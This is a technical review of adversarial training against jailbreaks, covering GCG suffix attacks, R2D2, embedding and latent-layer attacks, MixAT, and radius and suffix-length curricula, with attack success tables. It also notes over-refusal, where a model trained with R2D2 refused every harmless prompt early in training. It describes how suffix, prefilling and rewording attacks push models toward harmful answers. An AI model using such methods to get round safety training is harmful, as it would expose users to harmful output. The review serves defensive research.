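The saving matters because the search uses nearly all the compute. For a model with N parameters and a text of D tokens, Howe and colleagues estimate that running the model forward takes about 2ND arithmetic operations and that computing gradients backward takes another 4ND. Training on one example once therefore costs about 6ND. A GCG iteration costs 6ND for the gradient and then 2ND for each of the 128 candidate suffixes that it tests:

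$$6ND + 128 \times 2ND = 262ND$$

One iteration on one example thus takes about as much compute as training on that example 44 times. Over eight rounds, attacking 200 examples per round for a total of 316 iterations takes about 16.6 million ND, while training on 1,000 examples per round takes 48,000 ND. On these figures, searching for attacks takes about 345 times as much compute as training on them.

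The real ratio is lower, because the system can store its calculations for the text before the suffix and reuse them for every candidate. When the attacked tokens come at the start of the prompt, it can reuse little, so the attack needs much more compute.

These searches are still short. A 64-iteration attack tests 8,192 candidates, while Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that a standard GCG attack on a chatbot takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. Making a classifier choose the wrong one of two labels is probably easier than making a chatbot begin its reply with a particular sentence, so a schedule that ends at 64 iterations might be too weak for training a chatbot.

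### Robustness and clean accuracy

Howe and colleagues found that attack success fell early in adversarial training from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. They measured this drop using GCG with 128 iterations, twice as many as in the longest search used in training. Attack success later fell below 5% at every model size. On the spam task, an attack that had fooled Pythia models half the time succeeded less than 10% of the time after adversarial training that used 0.001% as much compute as pretraining.

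Image networks trained with the step curriculum had often failed against longer searches, but these classifiers remained robust when the search doubled in length. This test was milder than that of Cai and colleagues, who used searches many times longer than those in training.

Clean accuracy stayed the same or improved during training, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it for image classifiers. This may be because a suffix leaves the original text intact, so a classifier can learn to ignore the added tokens without changing how it processes the rest. An attack on an image changes the pixels that the network has to use.

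Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more compute in total. To keep the compute similar across sizes, Howe and colleagues trained the largest Pythia models for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60. They increased the search to 64 iterations only in each model's last round, so by round five the largest model was training on 64-iteration attacks and the smallest on attacks of about 13 iterations. Training on stronger attacks could explain some of the large models' apparent advantage per round.

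### Transfer to other attacks

Training against GCG also protected the classifiers against BEAST, a gradient-free attack that builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time. Robustness to BEAST rose with robustness to GCG, regardless of model size. BEAST was the weaker attack in these experiments because Howe and colleagues ran it with a smaller search than its developers had used for jailbreaks.

When GCG inserted the attack tokens 90% of the way through the prompt instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When GCG placed the tokens at the start, no model size was reliably robust, although Howe and colleagues ran this test with only one random seed because of the compute it required. The classifiers had evidently learned something about text near the end of a prompt, and training with longer suffix searches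 would not obviously teach them to withstand a prefix.

The benefit of training on very weak attacks is less clear. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, an earlier version of the study published in July 2024, Howe, Zajac and colleagues trained classifiers on suffixes of random tokens and tested them with GCG. The attack success rate fell below 25% after four rounds for models with more than 100 million parameters, but was still near 70% after ten rounds for smaller models. In the later experiments, however, larger models gained less than small ones from the same kind of training.

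The two versions differ in several ways, but the strength of the test may explain much of the conflict. The earlier test used 10 iterations of GCG, while the later evaluations of models trained on random suffixes used 128. Training on random suffixes may protect a large model from a short search but do little against a long one. If so, whether weak attacks at the start of a curriculum appear useful could depend on how strong the test is.

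### Attack compute against defence compute

Howe and colleagues also asked whether the attacker or the defender gains when both use more compute. For each model size, they plotted the compute GCG needed to succeed on 2% of inputs against the compute already used for adversarial training. Both axes were logarithmic, so a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the training compute also doubles the compute the attacker needs.

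The slope was below 1 at every size, so the attacker can keep the same success rate by increasing compute more slowly than the defender does. If the slope were 0.5, for example, four times as much training compute would only double the compute an attacker needs. The defender did even worse when the attacker used a different method or moved the attacked tokens.

The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, but this extends the trend beyond the sizes they tested.

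The slopes also depend on how the defender trains. Under the eight-round schedule, a search in the last round takes more than four times as many iterations as one in the first, so each later round has to add more robustness to justify the extra compute. Howe and colleagues note that attacks on a model's internal representations need less compute than GCG and might improve the defender's position relative to the attacker.

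### No constant-strength comparison

Howe and colleagues show that adversarial training with a rising schedule works on classifiers, but they report no comparison with a constant schedule, so their results don't establish whether the rise itself contributes to robustness. The eight-round schedule averages 39.5 iterations, so a constant 40 would have used almost the same compute and made a good control.

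The closest available comparison is the earlier version, which used a constant 10 iterations for up to 30 rounds on Pythia classifiers with at most 909 million parameters. Attack success still fell steeply and then levelled off, ending lower for larger models. Larger models also became robust in fewer rounds, so that finding doesn't depend on the schedule. Howe, Zajac and colleagues then tested the models with 30-iteration GCG, which defeated undefended classifiers almost every time. Against the adversarially trained models, it succeeded more often than the 10-iteration attack but much less often than against undefended ones.

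Constant weak attacks can therefore produce a fair amount of robustness, including some against a search three times as long. It is unclear how much a rising schedule would add, if anything, because the two versions differ in too many other ways. The earlier version began with 2,000 clean examples, added 200 attacks per round and trained on the whole collection each time. It also used 10 and 30 iterations in testing, while the later version used 64 and 128.

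### R2D2 and its pool of suffixes

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) is the best-known token-level adversarial training method for models that write replies. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) introduced it alongside a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours. R2D2 has no schedule for attack strength, but the way it saves compute means that its attacks come from longer searches as training proceeds.

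GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attacked prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to use eight attacked prompts in each of 500 training updates. Creating all 4,000 from scratch would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours. They instead borrowed an idea from fast adversarial training on images and kept a fixed pool of 180 prompts. Each update does the following:

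1. Draw eight prompts at random from the pool.
2. Run five more GCG steps on each, starting from its current text and using the current model.
3. Update the model with R2D2's three loss terms, using a fixed refusal as the safe answer.

The improved prompts then return to the pool. After every 50 updates, the algorithm resets a random 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

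Mazeika and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr, a chatbot built from the same base model without training to avoid harmful output. Llama 2 7B Chat, which did have extensive safety training, is a useful second comparison. The attack success rates over all the text behaviours in HarmBench were:

| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
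| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |
| None (the plain request) | about 65% | 14.2% | 0.8% |

R2D2 was by far the most robust to GCG and to AutoPrompt, GCG's predecessor. It was much less effective against PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary language. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that broad robustness may require training on several kinds of attack.

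The last row complicates the comparison with Zephyr, which complied with about 65% of plain harmful requests, leaving GCG little room to raise that rate. Much of R2D2's improvement may therefore come from learning to refuse harmful requests at all, which it might also have learned from training on plain requests. The comparison with Llama 2 is better evidence that training on GCG helps against GCG specifically, because GCG succeeded less often against R2D2 even though R2D2 was worse at refusing plain requests.

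### Whether the pool acts as a curriculum

The average search length can be estimated from R2D2's settings. In 50 updates, R2D2 draws 400 prompts from a pool of 180, so each prompt receives about 11 GCG steps on average. Without resets, this average would reach about 111 by the end of training, after 500 updates. Because R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool every 50 updates, the average instead rises to about 37 after 250 updates and 50 after 500. It therefore more than quadruples between updates 50 and 500, with most of the increase in the first half of training.

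Attacks don't necessarily become stronger at the same rate as their search steps accumulate. GCG took most of those steps against earlier versions of the model, which has since trained on many of the same prompts. The resets also put prompts with few search steps back into the pool throughout training. R2D2 resembles a mixture of attack strengths with a rising average more than a planned curriculum, and Mazeika and colleagues didn't compare it with a run in which the average stayed constant.

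If the rising average worked as a curriculum should, robustness would be expected to build up during training. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, followed an R2D2 run on Mistral 7B and found the opposite. They tested saved versions of the model in two ways, with a fixed set of GCG suffixes and with new attacks optimised against each version:

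| Training step | Fixed GCG suffixes | New GCG attacks | New AutoDAN attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 27.0% |

The perfect score at step 50 is misleading, because the model was also refusing every harmless prompt in an over-refusal test. As it began to answer harmless prompts again, attacks began to succeed. The first stage of this run therefore taught the model to refuse everything, which seems unlikely to prepare it for stronger attacks later.

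The fixed suffixes greatly understated the decline. At step 250, they succeeded 3.5% of the time, while new GCG attacks succeeded 41.5% of the time. Even so, the run was more robust to the fixed suffixes than a model that Lan and colleagues fine-tuned only on ordinary conversations, against which the suffixes succeeded 57.8% of the time at step 500.

The final 61.3% is also far above the 5.5% that Mazeika and colleagues measured for their R2D2 model, although they too ran GCG directly against the finished model. Lan and colleagues trained with LoRA and a single random seed, and they caution that the results may depend on such settings. Their result suggests that R2D2's robustness can vary considerably, but it doesn't show that the original model was equally vulnerable.

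## Increasing the size of the perturbation

A larger perturbation radius can raise the worst-case loss, whereas extra search steps only help an attack get closer to it. Raising the radius during training has helped some image classifiers a great deal. The nearest equivalent in language models is an attack on embeddings, and the main methods of this kind keep the radius fixed.

### Delayed learning in pretrained image networks

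Most adversarial curricula for images begin with random parameters. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) started from networks pretrained on unperturbed images. Chatbot developers similarly start from a capable model that attacks can easily fool. The researchers fine-tuned six pretrained networks on five image collections (aircraft, cars, birds, dogs and the general-purpose Caltech256) for 50 epochs each. They used APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with seven steps in training and ten in testing.

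The standard approach of attacking at the full radius from the first epoch often produced poor classifiers. For two of the networks, a radius of 4 on the 255-point brightness scale lowered clean accuracy by at least 10% compared with ordinary fine-tuning on every dataset. Even a radius of 1 could lower it by up to 14%. In the worst cases, the network classified fewer than 5% of clean images correctly, so pretraining had brought almost no benefit.

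The training curves suggest a reason. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out clean images starts to rise in the first epoch. In fine-tuning against attacks of radius 4, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, about epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Ngnawé and colleagues call this delayed task adaptation. Longer delays went with worse final accuracy, with a correlation above 90%. That alone doesn't prove that the delay lowers accuracy, since a hard dataset could cause both.

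They also tracked the loss on clean and attacked images separately. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the loss on clean images but raised it on attacked ones, so the two goals conflict near the pretrained starting point. Training with a fixed radius made little progress in reducing the loss on attacked images for about 20 epochs, and the loss on clean images was almost as high.

### A radius that starts at zero

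Their remedy is to let the network learn the task first. The radius at epoch t is ε(t) = α(t)ε_g, where ε_g is the final radius and

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

With T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, training uses clean images for the first quarter of the epochs, raises the perturbation radius steadily over the next half, and keeps it at its final value for the last quarter. If the final radius is 4, the radius at epoch 22 is 1.6. Ngnawé and colleagues chose both values based on their hardest case, in which ordinary fine-tuning came close to its final accuracy by epoch 11 and fixed-radius training began to learn at around epoch 37.

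These are the results at radius 4 for SWIN, a transformer network for images:

| Dataset | Fixed radius, clean | Fixed radius, attacked | Schedule, clean | Schedule, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7% | 4.8% | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| Cars | 60.2% | 29.7% | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| Birds | 72.3% | 41.9% | 82.3% | 41.6% |
| Dogs | 61.9% | 26.9% | 72.7% | 24.3% |
| Caltech256 | 80.0% | 57.2% | 85.4% | 56.4% |

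On aircraft, training with a fixed radius produced a useless classifier, while the schedule produced a working one. On birds, dogs and Caltech256, where the fixed radius had already produced a reasonable network, the schedule raised clean accuracy but slightly lowered accuracy under attack.

The other networks show the same division. At radius 4, the schedule gave higher clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and dataset, and higher accuracy under attack in 21. At radius 8, where the fixed approach failed almost everywhere, the schedule was more robust in 27 of 30 combinations according to the results table, although the text gives 28. But a network can be more robust than a failed one and still perform poorly. The scheduled SWIN classified only 22.4% of attacked aircraft correctly at that radius.

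The large gains are more credible for two reasons. Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the fixed radius and then reused those settings for the schedule, so better tuning can't explain the schedule's advantage. They also repeated some tests with AutoAttack, which had exposed weaknesses in earlier curricula. SWIN's accuracy on attacked images fell only from 32.0% to 31.4% for aircraft and from 43.2% to 42.0% for cars.

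They also proposed a new measure, expected robustness, which averages accuracy over every radius from zero to the final one:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_{\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon$$

A network whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% on clean images to 40% at the final radius scores 60% on this measure. The schedule had the higher score in all 30 combinations at both radii, including dogs at radius 4, where SWIN's score rose from 44.2% to 48.5% even though its accuracy at the full radius fell. The measure suits settings where the size of the perturbation varies at random. An attacker who can choose the size will use the full radius, so ordinary accuracy under attack is the better guide in that case.

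### Which part of the schedule matters

Ngnawé and colleagues varied T₁ and T₂ for SWIN on the cars dataset. These are the results at radius 4:

| Radius is zero until epoch | Radius is full from epoch | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 78.4% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 64.2% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8% | 35.8% |

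Raising the radius gradually seems to matter more than starting with clean examples. When the radius jumped from zero to 4 at epoch 12, accuracy collapsed and never recovered, even though the network had already learned to recognise the cars. A slow rise with no clean phase did far better. A rise that takes too long also hurts, because it leaves little time at the full radius. Reaching the full radius by epoch 25 gave about five points more accuracy under attack than the default schedule, and lowered clean accuracy by less than four points.

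Another of their experiments comes close to the random-order control that most adversarial curricula lack. It draws a new radius at random between zero and the maximum for each epoch. The average is half the final radius, and the default schedule has the same average over its 50 epochs, so the two runs differ little in the total amount of perturbation. At a maximum radius of 4, the accuracies under attack were:

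| Network and dataset | Fixed | Random | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIN, aircraft | 4.8% | 7.9% | 32.0% |
| SWIN, cars | 29.7% | 35.3% | 43.2% |
| SWIN, Caltech256 | 57.2% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-50, aircraft | 2.9% | 8.8% | 11.1% |
| ResNet-50, cars | 2.9% | 8.9% | 19.3% |

When the radii come in random order on aircraft, SWIN loses nearly all of the gain, but ResNet-50 keeps most of it. The control is imperfect because the schedule spends a quarter of its epochs at zero and another quarter at the maximum, while random draws spread evenly between them. Shuffling the schedule's own 50 radii would have isolated the effect of order. Even so, this comparison provides stronger evidence for such an effect than any of the experiments with rising step counts.

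A progress-based version also worked. It waits until clean accuracy stops improving, then raises the radius steadily until the end of training. SWIN reached 29.4% accuracy on attacked images of aircraft and 38.4% on those of cars with this version, a few points below the fixed timetable. Since the radius reaches its full size only at the end, the lower robustness may be unrelated to how this version chooses when to start raising it.

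How much the schedule helps depends on how weak the starting network is. When SWIN had been adversarially pretrained, a fixed radius gave 56.5% accuracy on attacked aircraft images and the schedule gave 49.9%. Starting from an ordinary SWIN, the schedule reached only 32.0%. For these datasets, a robust starting point helped more than any schedule, but such networks are scarce because robust pretraining takes a lot of compute.

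Earlier experiments with increasing the radius during training had mixed results, and all used networks trained from random parameters. According to Ngnawé and colleagues, Pang and colleagues found little benefit in residual networks such as ResNet, while Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal found that both clean and robust accuracy improved in vision transformers. Ding, Sharma and colleagues saw gains only at a very large radius of 24. The new results agree with the MNIST experiment by Sitawarin and colleagues, in which a network learned nothing when trained on full-strength attacks but did learn when the early attacks were weak.

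### A related curriculum for CLIP

In *DAC-LoRA*, Umrajkar (2025) reports a similar rescue with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The attacks change only the images, not the text, and the task is image classification. The method fine-tunes CLIP with LoRA on a few examples per class. Its curriculum keeps the radius constant and raises the attack's quality, using Wang and colleagues' first-order stationary condition to decide when to stop PGD early.

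With one version of CLIP, LoRA training on full PGD attacks left clean accuracy at 4.8% on a dataset of pet photographs and 1.1% on a dataset of human actions. With the curriculum, clean accuracy was 82.0% and 71.9%, and accuracy under attack was 44.5% and 37.8%. On Caltech101, where full-strength training had not collapsed, the curriculum raised accuracy under attack from 61.0% to 72.9%.

The curriculum may not explain the whole result, because Umrajkar's method also adds a second loss term that keeps the network's representations of the clean and attacked versions of an image similar. It is unclear from the description whether the comparison run had the same term. The robustness tests also used only a standard PGD attack. Still, the experiment shows that adversarial training can ruin a pretrained model even when LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged. This matters for chatbots because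 most of the continuous methods for them also use LoRA.

### How an embedding attack works

Pixels and embeddings are both continuous, so a developer could apply the same schedule to a language model's embeddings. Continuous adversarial training already supplies the attack. In the version by Xhonneux and colleagues, training starts with a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a fixed refusal y ("Sorry, I can't do that"). The attack looks for a shift δ of the request's embeddings e that makes the harmful answer more likely, and repeats this step ten times:

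$$\delta \leftarrow \delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid e+\delta)\big), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for each token } i$$

The limit ε applies to each token separately, so the attacker can make a larger total perturbation to a longer request. Xhonneux and colleagues measure ε relative to the average length of the model's embeddings. They set it to 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, which lets the attack move each embedding by up to 5% of that length.

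The model then trains on the shifted request. The loss adapts R2D2's three terms, with (x_u, y_u) standing for an ordinary conversation:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\tfrac12\log p_\theta(y\mid e+\delta)+\tfrac12\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid e+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The second term has no lower limit, because the model can always make the harmful answer less likely. In early trials this term dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore flatten the first two terms once they pass set thresholds. They also use seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request.

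A second version trains without ordinary conversations. It measures how much the model's preference for the refusal over the harmful answer exceeds the original model's, and trains that difference towards a fixed target. Because the target is finite, training does not keep pushing the model away from its original behaviour.

### Why it costs less than GCG

Each step of the embedding attack requires one forward and one backward pass through the model, so ten steps take 20 passes. R2D2 runs five GCG steps per prompt and tests 512 candidates at each step, which takes 2,570 passes, or about 128 times as many.

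The ratio for a whole training run is less certain. The ratio of 299 that Xhonneux and colleagues emphasise compares R2D2 with their second version. For their main version, the ratio calculated from the same table is about 708. Both ratios are based on an assumed 2,000 R2D2 updates with 32 attacked prompts in each, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 updates with eight.

The main version of training with embedding attacks takes 780 updates of 3.2 seconds each, or about 42 minutes on one A100 processor. Mazeika and colleagues reported 128 processor-hours for R2D2, about 185 times as much processor time. The hardware set-ups differ, but an embedding attack is clearly fast enough to run anew on every training prompt.

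### Robustness to real prompts

No user can type a shifted embedding, so the test is whether the training also protects against text. Xhonneux and colleagues attacked their models with GCG, with the rewording attack PAIR, and with AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts by a genetic algorithm. The table gives attack success rates before and after training with the main version:

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
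|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Each percentage is based on 40 requests, so one request changes it by 2.5 points. The drop in GCG's success rate is far too large to be due to chance. PAIR's success rate barely fell against two of the four models, so protection against suffixes doesn't guarantee protection against fluent rewording.

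The attack was necessary. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the second version on Gemma without shifting the embeddings, GCG's success fell by only 2.5 points. The number of attack steps mattered much less. Training with a single large step lowered GCG's success by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps. If one step is enough, a curriculum that gradually adds steps would do little for this kind of training, and the radius is the more natural measure of difficulty to raise.

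Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, repeated the main method on six models with 100 harmful requests. GCG's success rate fell on all of them, from 84.6% to 12.6% for Vicuna 7B and from 71.2% to 20.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. These rates are averages over five replies to each attacked prompt. When one harmful reply out of five counted as a success, GCG succeeded on 41% of prompts against the trained Qwen model, about twice the average rate. An attacker can usually resubmit a prompt, so the higher figure is more realistic.

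### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the model. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, which every layer reads and updates. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) lets the attack alter these lists at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit on the size of the change at each layer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues hypothesized that hidden layers represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so an attack there might reach the source of a harmful behaviour more directly.

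The attack searches for changes that make a harmful answer more likely and a refusal less likely, and the model then trains to refuse despite them. It touches only the tokens of the request, not those of the answer. In the jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with embedding attacks, so their results don't isolate the hidden layers. For Llama 3 8B, averaged over three runs, the attack success rates were:

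| Attack | Original | Refusal training only | With embedding and hidden-layer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Prefilled answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Refusal training uses the same pairs of harmful and harmless answers without perturbation, and it accounts for most of the improvement against GCG. The perturbations helped more against PAIR, where refusal training alone reduced robustness. For Gemma, fine-tuning without attacks hardly helped. The two experiments used different losses, data and judges, so it's hard to tell why their results differ, but the difference is a reason to always include the no-attack comparison.

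On Llama 2, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with about 1/36 of the processor-hours. An untargeted variant, which pushes the model away from the refusal without steering it toward a particular harmful answer, did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

### Adding rewritten prompts

*MixAT* keeps the embedding attack and changes its starting point. Before shifting any embeddings, it often replaces the request x with a persuasive rewording of it. The set of allowed attacks becomes

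$$\mathcal{N}(x)=\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

where 𝓡(x) contains the rewordings. For each batch, the algorithm uses rewordings with probability α and plain requests otherwise. The rewordings come from PAP, a cheap attack with a fixed list of persuasion strategies.

*MixAT* also reports how many requests succumb to at least one attack in its test suite, which better reflects an attacker who can try several. These are its results for Zephyr 7B:

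| Training | GCG | PAIR | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Rewordings only | 55% | 15% | 77.5% |
| Embedding attack only | 12.5% | 55% | 67.5% |
| Either one, chosen per batch | 10% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Embedding attack on top of rewordings | 12.5% | 0% | 15% |
| The same, with GCG suffixes added | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% |

Training on the embedding attack provides most of the protection against GCG, and training on the rewordings provides most of the protection against PAIR. Training on both, but never in the same prompt, achieves most of the overall gain. Adding real suffixes lowered GCG's success further but took eight times as much computation. These results suggest that training on a wider variety of attacks protects against PAIR better than training only on embedding attacks around the original request can.

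### The radius in theory

Fu and Wang tried to explain why training on shifted embeddings should protect against changes to the text. They analysed a much simpler problem, in which a model has to learn a pattern from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains N pairs of an input x and an answer y, where y is a weighted sum of the entries of x, with new hidden weights in each prompt. The model then has to predict the answer for one more input. In training, an attacker shifts the embeddings of all N inputs by up to ε. At test time, an attacker changes the last M raw inputs by up to ρ, which stands in for an adversarial suffix.

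For a transformer with one simplified attention layer, they proved that the error under the test attack is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i(W)^4}{\sigma_{\min}(W)^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

W is the model's embedding matrix. Its singular values σᵢ measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. If W stays the same, a larger training radius increases the denominator and lowers the bound. Fu and Wang conclude that embedding attacks provably protect against attacks on the input.

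The proof makes several simplifying assumptions. The attention is linear, without the usual softmax, and the parameters start from a special symmetric arrangement. Embeddings have no more dimensions than the raw inputs. The training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, not the loss itself. The task is to predict a number, so the model has nothing that corresponds to a refusal.

The constant at the end is a more serious limitation. In the proof it equals the average squared size of the correct answer, and a model that always predicts zero has an error no larger than that. So the bound never guarantees that the trained model does better than one that ignores its prompt. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, the predictions also shrink towards zero as ε grows, if W is held fixed. A very large radius would then make the model robust because it had stopped responding to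 its input, much as a chatbot can resist every attack by refusing every request.

The size of the effect is also unclear at realistic radii. If the smallest singular value is 1, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.1 increases the denominator from about 1.000006 to 1.0001, so the bound hardly changes. The radius matters in this formula only when it is comparable with the smallest singular value.

None of this favours a rising radius over a constant one. The theorem describes the model at the end of training with a single ε and has no variable for the order of training. At most, it supports ending at a reasonably large radius.

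### Language models still train at a fixed radius

The published methods for language models each specify a constant radius. Xhonneux and colleagues list one value per model, and the warm-up in their settings applies to the learning rate. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their limits by trying several values, and the definition in *MixAT* has a single ε. Fu and Wang used a radius of 0.05 throughout their main experiments.

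Some researchers have compared radii by training a separate model at each one. Fu and Wang trained versions of Vicuna and Qwen at seven radii from 0 to 0.1. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes copies of GPT-2 Small trained at 0.05, 0.075 and 0.10 times the average embedding length. Such comparisons can help a developer choose a final radius, but they can't show whether increasing the radius gradually to that value would be better.

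Even the effect of a larger constant radius is uncertain. Xhonneux and colleagues tested radii from 0.0125 to 0.1 on Gemma. They report in the main text that larger radii made the model more robust and less capable, but in an appendix they describe the same plot as showing the opposite. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and its resistance to GCG, but their p-value fits a comparison of only four models, all versions of Gemma.

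### Would a rising radius help a chatbot?

The case for trying a gradual increase in radius is an analogy with the image networks of Ngnawé and colleagues. Like those networks, chatbots begin as capable models with little resistance to attack, and adversarial training can damage them early on. In the R2D2 run that Lan and colleagues followed, the model refused every harmless prompt in their test at step 50. Starting with a radius near zero might let the model learn which requests to refuse before it has to do so under strong attack.

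However, the analogy is weak in one respect. The image networks had to learn new categories during fine-tuning, with a randomly initialised output layer, and full-strength attacks delayed that learning. A chatbot may have no early phase that needs protection from strong attacks. The loss for continuous adversarial training also includes ordinary conversations from the first update, so the chatbot always has some unattacked text to learn from, whereas the image networks trained at a fixed radius had no unattacked images.

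For images, developers train up to the radius that they will use in testing. The embedding radius has no such target, because a suffix attack adds new tokens and leaves those of the request unchanged. The radii in use are also too small to turn one typical token into another. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 times that length apart, and the perturbation can move an embedding by only 0.05 or 0.1 times that length. Protection against GCG therefore has to come from generalisation, and it's an open question which radius, or sequence of radii, generalises best.

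A schedule would also have to match the attack's steps to the radius, ε. Fu and Wang's attack takes ten steps of length 0.01. At a radius of 0.05, it can reach the limit in five steps and use the other five to improve its direction. At 0.1, it reaches the limit only if all ten steps point the same way. Raising the radius further without lengthening the steps would not make the attack stronger. APGD largely avoids this problem for images by adapting its step size.

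Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether their method works for language or with LoRA fine-tuning. Testing it on a chatbot would be fairly quick, since a run of continuous adversarial training can take less than an hour. The schedule would save little computation, because an embedding attack takes the same ten steps at any radius above zero, so it would be worth using only if it improved robustness or reduced needless refusals.

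## Suffix length as a measure of difficulty

An attacker with 100 tokens to fill has far more strings to choose from than one with 20, so a longer suffix enlarges the set of allowed attacks, much as a larger perturbation radius does for images. A curriculum could therefore train a chatbot on short suffixes first and gradually lengthen them. Howe and colleagues used ten-token suffixes throughout training and increased only the number of search steps.

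The main evidence on length comes from *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025). Fu and colleagues trained chatbots on GCG suffixes of one length and attacked them with suffixes of another. Training on 20-token suffixes substantially protected the chatbots against suffixes of up to 120 tokens. They also proved that, in a much simpler model, the training length has to grow only with the square root of the attack length.

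### A model that learns from its prompt

The theorem concerns the simplified regression task that Fu and Wang later used to analyse embedding attacks. A one-layer transformer with linear attention receives N worked examples, each consisting of a list x of d numbers and an answer y, and must predict the answer for a final query x_q.

The suffix consists of M more examples just before the query. Their answers are correct for the original inputs, but the attacker then shifts each input x by up to ε to maximize the model's squared error on the query. The limit ε represents the constraint that the vocabulary imposes on a token attack, where the attacker can put any token in a given position but only tokens.

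Fu and colleagues train the model against attacks of length M_train and test it against attacks of length M_test. They could not solve the attacker's problem exactly, so they train on an upper bound on the true adversarial loss and work out exactly where this training converges.

The trained model multiplies each example's input by its answer, averages the results over all n examples, and applies a learned matrix A:

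$$\hat y=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} A\,x_q$$

If the entries of x are independent and have a variance of 1, A simply multiplies by a number a:

$$a=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1+d}{n}+\varepsilon^2 d\left(\dfrac{M_{\text{train}}}{n}\right)^2},\qquad n=N+M_{\text{train}}$$

Suppose d is 20, ε² is 20 and the training prompts have 100 examples. Without any attack, a is 0.83, so on a long clean prompt the model's predictions average 83% of the right answer. Training with 5 attacked examples among the 100 lowers this to 45%, and training with 20 lowers it to 6%. The model becomes robust by shrinking all its predictions towards zero, including those on clean prompts.

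This shrinkage explains the square root. Once the last term in the denominator dominates, a falls roughly as 1/M_train², while the attacker's effect on the average grows at most in proportion to M_test. The attack therefore adds an error to the prediction roughly proportional to M_test/M_train², so doubling the training length offsets an attack four times as long.

### The bound and its limits

Fu and colleagues' main result puts an upper limit on the error under attack:

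$$\text{error}\;\le\;C_1 d+\frac{C_2 d^2}{N}+C_3 N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}$$

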